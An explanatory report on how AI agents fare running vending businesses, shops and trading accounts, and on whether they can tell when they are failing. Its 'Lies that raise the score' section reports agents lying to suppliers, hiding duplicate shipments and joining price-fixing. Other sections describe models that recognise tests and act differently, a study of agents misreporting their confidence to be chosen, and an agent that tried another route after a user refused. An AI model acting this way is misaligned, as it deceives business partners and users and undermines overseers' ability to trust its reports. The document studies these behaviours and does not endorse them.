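Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied its money by sixteen in Vending-Bench but lost 11% in the football betting benchmark. The vending machine had no competitor at its location, so an agent that kept it full of popular drinks at a sensible price would make money in most weeks. In the betting market, an agent without special knowledge loses on average whatever it does. A high balance in Vending-Bench shows that an agent can keep a profitable routine going for a long time, which the first models often couldn't do. It is weaker evidence of whether the agent would notice that the routine had stopped making money.

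Even on the simulated business, the best agents fall far short of what is possible. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. Gemini 4 Carbon reached about a quarter of that. Because the estimate assumes a strong strategy, it doesn't show that a typical shop owner would beat the agents.

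Comparing agents with a simple program is more useful, because the user could run the program instead. *AutoVend* (2026) makes this comparison for a larger business, in which one agent manages 20 machines in factories, offices, campuses and housing blocks, supplied from a shared warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that ordered and distributed stock by fixed rules. As with the brake pads, a user may do better by leaving routine ordering to an algorithm.

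Competition lowers the scores. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other. Over four games between the three September models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Sol and Grok earned about a quarter less than when each had the location to itself, and Opus about an eighth less. Opus finished $1,300 behind Grok when they ran separately but slightly ahead in the Arena, so competition may change how agents rank, though four games can't establish that.

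### Lies that raise the score

Some of the money came from deception. Opus 5.5 once took the prices its previous distributor had charged, lowered them by about a fifth, and gave them to a new supplier as the real ones. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was already getting a discount its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy in its notes not to mention duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so memory errors don't explain these cases.

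The models' behavior changed between versions as much as their scores did. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and rejected them all. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, but Sol is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers.

Under its instructions, only the agent's bank balance after one year counts, so an agent that lies successfully scores higher, and any damage to its reputation after the year ends does not affect its score. A real shop would have to keep dealing with the same wholesalers, and its owner could be liable for what the agent told them. Lying to a supplier does not serve such an owner, though it may look like good adaptation to the test's incentives.

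### Agents that suspect a test

A simulation can also mislead when the agent recognises it. Claude Fable 5.2 identified its runs as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, according to a post by Andon Labs relayed by 新智元. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the model's low score.

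The suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does contain dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But a model with this information can be cautious with suppliers without having learned anything from them, so its caution is a poor guide to how it would respond to evidence in an unfamiliar market.

An agent that knows it is in a simulation can also act less scrupulously. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (AI Engineer, 2026), Andon Labs quoted Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. It might pay real customers, and it might also order more boldly from real suppliers. Its simulated balance can therefore overestimate or underestimate what it would earn in a real shop.

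## What happened when agents acted for real people with real money?

Simulations leave out real customers, who may change their minds, bargain harder or trick an agent for fun. Since 2025, several companies have let agents sell employees' belongings, run small shops and trade with real money. Most of these trials had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of why. The most informative trial with a comparison group was a flea market at Anthropic.

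### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.
2. The answers became the instructions for that employee's own agent, which had $100 to spend.
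3. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging service.
4. No employee could step in. The agents didn't ask for approval and couldn't consult their users during a negotiation.
5. The employees met and swapped the goods. Each received a gift card for $100, plus or minus whatever their agent had earned or spent.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents with so little supervision outside an experiment.

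The company also ran three more copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, goods and interviews. Two of the four markets, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Employees didn't know that the models varied, and they learned which market was real only after rating the deals from all four.

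Random assignment makes it possible to tell what the model itself contributed. If employees had chosen their own model, those with the most desirable belongings might have preferred Opus, and it would have been hard to tell whether the model or the belongings explained their higher earnings. A coin flip gives both models equally good belongings to sell, on average. Each mixed market had its own coin flip, and 28 people had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, with the same goods and instructions. Anthropic could therefore also compare the same person's results under each model.

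### What the stronger model was worth

This table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
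| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average user made between five and six deals per market, so two more deals is a large difference. The price effects are also large compared with the median price of $12, though less so compared with the mean of $20.05. A user with three sales and three purchases would have come out about $15 ahead with Opus. In two of the four markets, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer, for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

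The size of the price effects is uncertain. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The prices also come only from completed deals, which weren't a random sample. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate how much better Opus agents bargained if those agents were also better at finding promising deals.

Users also wouldn't all gain this much if everyone switched to Opus. When two agents would have made a deal anyway, a better price for one user is a worse price for the other. Opus agents may also have got some of the two extra deals by closing them before Haiku agents could. An all-Haiku market would have helped to show how much of the gain came at other users' expense, but Anthropic didn't run one.

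### What users asked for and what they noticed

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After controlling for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what sellers earned. The instructions also didn't clearly change the chance of a sale. Buyers who gave them paid $0.56 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.778).

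These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because employees chose their own instructions. People who ask for a tough negotiator may differ from others in what they own and how much they want to sell it. Anthropic also points to an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which users' prompts did affect how well their agents performed. The agents in Project Deal could follow instructions about style. One employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent played the part throughout.

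Most employees seem not to have noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 ranked the Opus market's results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku market's. A split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time if nobody had a preference.

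However, users may still be able to tell the difference. If 70% of users preferred what Opus got them, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about half the time. The fairness scale may also hide differences. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, an agent that got the better deal both as a buyer and as a seller would get ratings above and below 4, which would cancel out in the average. Employees also gave all these ratings before receiving any goods.

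When people met to swap their goods, one of them received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the agent had guessed his taste, but he presumably didn't need a second one. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking one question, but the rules didn't allow it. Better bargaining could only have lowered the price. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new home. This did no harm among colleagues, but if an agent told a stranger something like this, its user might have to answer for it.

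### How far Project Deal reaches

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the agents, and they spent money the company gave them. Everyone worked in the same office, so cheating a buyer would have been embarrassing. Every agent was a version of Claude, and nobody tried to manipulate them as sellers did in Magentic Marketplace. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It also designed, ran and analysed the trial itself, although it did publish an unflattering result about its smaller model.

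In the trial, agents completed hundreds of small deals between cooperative people, and the choice of model affected the price. These results can't tell us how often an agent would lose money to a stranger trying to cheat it.

Some research has looked at agents in live shops, but these agents worked for the seller rather than the shopper. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study in which sellers' shopping assistants raised sales and reduced returns.

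Fewer returns suggest that the assistants didn't simply talk people into buying things they didn't want. But the assistants' user was the seller, and the shoppers still made their own decisions.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025, Anthropic also let an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in the company's lunchroom. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Futurism's Noor Al-Sibai. The agent's instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers on Slack and set prices.

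Claudius, an AI agent running a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money in the first phase of the experiment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, reports that employees had talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs changed several things at once. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius records of its customers and item costs, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. They also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent designed custom merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Claudius still had to go through a human to buy anything, so it never had full control of the money.

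Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But it still couldn't reliably make a profit, even on its most popular items. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the better model contributed. Anthropic believes the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes. The checks led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times.

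The chief executive, Seymour, was less useful. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount cost only part of it. It turned down more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times that number. Anthropic attributes this to Seymour and Claudius running on the same model and sharing its weaknesses.

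Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement. When the company put the system in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters found creative ways to get free goods. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the agent there was also quickly manipulated. A shop that makes money from friendly regulars may still lose money when new customers arrive.

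Other mistakes happened because the agents didn't know or check something. Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After hearing about shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. It also believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for his favourite name for the chief executive.

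### From a vending machine to a staffed shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist (2026). It had a budget of $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It chose the products, set the prices, and advertised for, interviewed and hired the staff.

Luna got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule anyone to work. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports large unnecessary orders. One was for candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely.

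At the company's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

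Mona adapted to the evidence of spoiled tomatoes by choosing canned ones, but this didn't serve the user, because customers don't want canned tomatoes in a fresh sandwich. Simulations such as Vending-Bench include everything that affects sales in the program, whereas much of what matters in a real café is so obvious to the staff that nobody thinks to write it down.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, though people do all the physical work. The baristas also contributed to a decision by telling Mona that the eggs couldn't be cooked in the kitchen. An agent without staff like this might do worse, so the results reflect the work of both the agent and its staff.

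### Trading with real money

Trading gives a clearer score than shopkeeping because each account has a balance that anyone can check. In Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gives each model real money and lets it trade without human intervention, as Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes. In the first season, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks with the same instructions and $10,000 each. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives the results:

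| Model | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together, the six lost 28% of their money.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, again with $10,000 each per contest. They lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. ForkLog quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, so the other seven models had two profitable results out of 28.

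A longer trial took place on prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the Kalshi exchange for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, search the web and keep notes, but couldn't put more than 15% of their account into one market. In this table, the returns for the last 23 days are calculated from the published returns.

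| Model | First 34 days | Last 23 days | Whole period | Settled bets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models differed because of how accurately they predicted events, not because of luck. The table gives reason to doubt this, because the ranking in the last 23 days is almost the reverse of the ranking in the first 34. A user who picked the early leader would have done worse in the later period than one who picked the early loser. The two weakest models may have lost less later because they traded less, but that would not show that the early leaders predicted better.

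The share of bets won is also an imperfect measure of skill. A contract that costs 20 cents is a good purchase even if it wins only 30% of the time. GLM-4.7 lost the least money although it won fewer than a third of its settled bets. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled bets were about the weather, so the trial provides little evidence about other kinds of prediction.

### Why a few weeks of returns prove so little

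Suppose a skilled agent beats the market by 10 percentage points a year on average, and that luck typically moves its yearly result by 20 points in either direction (one standard deviation). Skill adds up in proportion to time. Luck grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Over two weeks, or 1/26 of a year, this gives

skill: 10% / 26 ≈ 0.4%
luck: 20% / √26 ≈ 3.9%.

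Luck is ten times larger than skill. An agent with no skill at all, but with the same amount of luck, would finish ahead of the skilled one 47% of the time. For skill to be twice as large as luck after T years,

10 × T = 2 × 20 × √T,

which gives T = 16 years. Cryptocurrencies and borrowed money make luck larger still.

Choosing the winner afterwards makes luck even harder to rule out. Halfway through Alpha Arena's first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a program that traded the same assets at random, and it did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. If six such programs traded independently, the chance that at least one would do as well as the leader is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. After the halfway point, the market turned and most of the gains disappeared. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 such contests, according to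 Business Standard. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Grok 4.20 made a profit in four contests, but all four took place in the same two weeks and in the same part of the stock market, so they don't count as four independent successes. A version of the same model later took part in Prediction Arena, where it was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days in a row of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in about five hours, when several related bets went wrong together, and it finished down 20%.

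Historical simulations can cover many years. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of JPMorgan's agents beat both a standard mix of stocks and bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Unlike in a live trial, however, the models' training data may have included the years being tested, as with the football results in KellyBench.

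### What the losses do show

Trading costs are easier to detect than skill because they always reduce returns. Given the same instructions in one of the stock contests, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involved a tenth of the account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, Grok would have paid about 0.8% of its account in costs over the two weeks, and Qwen about 7%. Nof1 said that trading costs dominated the results of its early runs.

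Costs on prediction markets can be higher. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. With a 2-cent gap, an agent that buys a contract at 50 cents and immediately sells it at 48 loses 4%. The models closed at least half of their positions early, and most models lost money on average when they did.

Agents that did nothing often did best. The same six models traded on a second exchange, Polymarket, for four weeks and lost 1.1% on average. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, at 0%, because it never traded. In a one-week contest in July 2026, described in Cryptoast's *Trading crypto*, several agents started with $999 each. Only Grok made a profit, of $3.69, and it was the agent that left its holdings unchanged all week. In KellyBench, betting only pennies would likewise have beaten every model's average.

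Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who actively trade individual stocks also lose money or do worse than the market. So these results show that handing the decision to an agent doesn't remove the usual reasons for losing, but they don't show that agents are worse traders than the people who might use them.

The trials also suggest that models have default trading strategies. Claude rarely bet on falling prices in the cryptocurrency contest, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, and Azhang told Business Standard that Claude mostly bet on rising prices in the stock contests. Gemini did bet on falling prices in both kinds of contest. Before trusting an agent that favours rising prices, a user would need to see how it performs when the market falls.

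The software around the model matters too. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs in live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that the designs behaved very differently, while the choice of model had less effect on the results.

So if a model made or lost money in one of these contests, another product built on the same model won't necessarily do the same.

A default can also conflict with what the user wants. Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching a Claude agent to trade as he would, then gave it $100,000 in simulated money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026), the agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to push it towards riskier trades. After these changes, it gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the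 S&P 500 index of large US companies. With the amount of luck assumed above, an agent with no skill would beat the index by that much in about one month out of three.

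## Can the agent or the user tell when it is failing?

An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if it passes the decisions it is likely to get wrong to its user. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent faces 100 decisions and would get 10 of them wrong. It passes 20 to the owner and makes the other 80 itself. If those 20 include 8 of the 10 it would get wrong, and the owner gets all 20 right, 2 errors remain. If the agent picks the 20 at random, the owner does the same amount of work, but the 20 include only 2 of those 10 on average, so 8 errors remain.

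For only 2 errors to remain, the agent must be less confident about its bad decisions than about its good ones, and must report its confidence truthfully. The owner must also recognise a bad decision when he sees one.

### Predictions before, during and after a task

Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows how many of the shop agent's 10 bad decisions would be among the 20 decisions it is least confident about. This assumes that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad decisions.

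| AUROC | Bad decisions among the 20 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.70 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.85 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.90 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of each model did the task, and another estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. In a variant, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its final estimate.

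| | Actual success | Predicted afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points, and none separated successes from failures well. Seeing the finished work didn't help, perhaps because a faulty program can look complete. With only 100 tasks, most of these scores are uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction, so the differences between the columns could be due to chance.

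Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful for predicting failure. Its average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A user who stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend in older Claude models, which became more overconfident as they worked. The study asked the working agent itself to predict its success and used a different set of programming tasks, which may explain the difference. Models that reason before answering predicted their success no better than the others.

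Agents judged their own success much more accurately in research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web. Confidence at the last step predicted whether the answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal scored above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a search they didn't finish. Restarting the agent when its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway.

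An agent's final confidence may be more informative when it answers a question that contains clues, because it can check its answer against them. An agent selling for a shop can't check whether a better buyer will appear. The shop would also have to ask for the agent's confidence just before the agent accepts an offer, while someone else can still take over the decision.

An agent's confidence can also have a good AUROC and still be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on simulated household tasks. For one of them, confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.88, but it separated good and bad attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.65. The number of steps taken was a better predictor of which attempts were good, at 0.75. Such an agent could tell the shop which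 kinds of sale it finds difficult, but it could not reliably report that it had just mishandled one.

### Correcting confidence and choosing a threshold

Looking for bugs made agents less overconfident in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The share of failures that received at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. But GPT's confidence fell equally on successes and failures, so looking for bugs did not help tell them apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on failures, but the difference could be due to chance.

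If an agent is always too confident by the same amount, the shop can use past results to measure that amount and subtract it from the agent's confidence. This helps the agent decide how many decisions to hand over, but it doesn't change which 20 it is least sure about.

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine paid programming tasks in a row. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and each model could solve about half of the tasks. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per task offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the tasks and made a profit, although it became no better at telling which ones it could solve. The models' choices were roughly rational given how likely they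 thought they were to succeed, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

The right threshold depends on the costs. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average. It should hand over when this exceeds the cost of the owner's time, which means when

p < 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error).

If a decision takes $5 of the user's time and an error costs $20, the agent should hand the decision to the user when its confidence is below 75%. If an error costs $200, the threshold is 97.5%. Both thresholds assume that the user always decides correctly.

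DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models against this rule, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. They usually told the model how often a simple rule was right in similar cases. GPT-5 mini acted more often than it handed the decision over once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5 nano needed 91%. Users would therefore get very different amounts of work back from these two models without having asked for that difference.

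When the penalty for an error was four times that for a handover, GPT-5 mini chose correctly between acting and handing over 65% of the time. Stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning raised this to 87%. Training a small Qwen model to write out the calculation raised its score to 100%. The score fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure used in the calculation, because the model had not learned to estimate that probability and made one up.

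To test its agent before use, a shop could adapt the scoring of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which measures whether agents ask for help when information is missing. The score combines precision, the share of questions that were useful, with recall, the share of problems they resolved:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 10 of an agent's 100 decisions are bad and it hands over 20 that include 8 of the bad ones, its precision is 40%, its recall is 80% and its F1 score is 0.53. Handing over all 100 gives an F1 score of only 0.18, and never handing over gives 0.

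### The Confidence Game

So far, an overconfident agent has simply been wrong about itself. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that knows its chances but gains from being chosen. Their game has two rounds, and each round works as follows:

1. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (85% chance of success) or hard (15%).
2. It reports high or low confidence.
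3. The user either pays 0.10 to delegate or does the task himself, at a cost of 0.50. A completed task is worth 1, and the user never fails.
4. The user learns whether the agent would have succeeded only if he delegated.

Delegating is worth p − 0.10 to the user, where p is the agent's chance of success, and doing the task himself is worth 0.50, so he should delegate if p exceeds 60%. The agent gets its fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how often tasks are easy for the agent, or whether it is honest or strategic (willing to misreport for money).

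He can delegate only after a high report, always delegate, or never delegate. Suppose half of agents are honest, half of tasks are easy, and strategic agents always report high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, the user gets high reports on all 50 easy ones and on 25 of the 50 hard ones. The chance of success after a high report is then

(50 × 0.85 + 25 × 0.15) / 75 = 62%,

which is just enough to delegate. If only 30% of agents are honest, it falls to 56%, and the user should do every task himself. Honest agents then lose their work too, because he can't tell their reports from the others'. Always delegating makes sense only if he thinks the agent is so capable that even a low report probably comes from an easy task.

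Strategic agents won't keep reporting honestly in this game. Easy tasks also fail 15% of the time. If the user believed every report, he would therefore blame bad luck when a task failed after a high report, and the agent could lie without penalty.

Once the user suspects lies, the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next round's. Suppose one failure would end the user's trust, and the agent gives this round's fee a weight of δ and the next round's a weight of 1 − δ. A lie on a hard task earns the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent should always lie if δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), or δ > 0.46. If δ is lower, it should lie only some of the time. If its reputation would survive a failure, it should always lie.

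Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They varied the user's beliefs and the value of δ, and collected about 4,000 reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks. At the highest δ, when the user would trust a report of high confidence, theory predicts that the agent will lie on every hard task, but the model lied on 72% of them.

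The model seems to have lied less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate, not because it was reluctant to lie. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted users' decisions more accurately might therefore lie more.

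The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees, so the experiment doesn't show that agents lie about their confidence unprompted. Other wordings produced lies on 62% to 86% of hard tasks. The researchers also tested only this model.

In a more realistic version, the model answered mathematics questions without knowing its true chances of being right. The game widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 10 to 19 percentage points, but about two thirds of that increase came from an unexplained drop in accuracy and a third from higher stated confidence. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also halved, from 0.29 to 0.14, which is a clearer sign of distortion.

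Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believes such reports loses 68% of what he would gain by delegating to an honest agent. If he knew how the agent reports, he would recover only 29% of that loss, because he still couldn't tell which high reports are true. These figures assume that strategic agents always lie in the second round, an assumption the researchers did not test.

### What users notice

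Users often miss mistakes in work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the fault.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the tasks where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

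If the shop's owner corrected only 39% of the 8 bad decisions handed to him, about 7 errors would remain instead of 2. He might do better than the programmers, because the handover would alert him to a possible error.

That warning may wear off quickly. When a silent fault came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When they completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, and overall participants fixed silent faults about equally often before and after a visible failure.

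*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people step in when an agent gets stuck in a loop, ignores a requirement such as a price limit, or might do something they can't undo. A poor bargain may show none of these signs. In Project Deal, for example, most employees seem not to have noticed that they had the weaker model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, an assumption that failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

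### When approval requests lose their value

Asking the owner to approve every decision doesn't solve the problem. If he receives all 100 and has time to examine only 20, chosen at random, he will see 2 of the 10 bad ones on average, the same number as if the agent had handed over only 20 at random.

Some users stop checking the agent's actions entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the damage, and in 31, users approved requests that didn't show what the command would do. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

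The requests are often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind shows a single line of raw code, and previews of the resulting changes are much rarer. A request to "send message 14" would be nearly useless to the shop's owner, but "accept $200, which is $30 below the last three sales" would give the owner something to judge.

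Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user trusts the agent to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of fatigue, habit or pressure to finish. An agent that took these approvals as a sign of trust could wrongly learn to ask less often. Refusing doesn't always work either. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent tried another way. Companies often offer an automatic reviewer as the only alternative to asking the user, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that users may have little control over it.

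### Which signals can trigger a handover?

An outside check is the safest trigger because it doesn't depend on the agent knowing when it is wrong. The shop can set a minimum price, a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers, and have ordinary software block any decision that breaks these rules. It can also compare the agent's estimate with an independent one. In the football betting benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6's bet on Burnley would have been caught by a rule that sent a bet to a person whenever the agent's estimate was far from the odds. A decision can pass these checks and still be bad, because each check catches only the problems it covers.

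Disagreement between runs is another useful warning. The owner can have the agent decide ten times whether to accept $200, without letting it reply to the buyer. If it accepts six times and refuses four, it should hand the decision to the owner. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) points out that this check needs no access to the inside of the model. But the check takes ten times the computation, and it is much harder for a whole negotiation, where the buyer's replies depend on what the agent writes.

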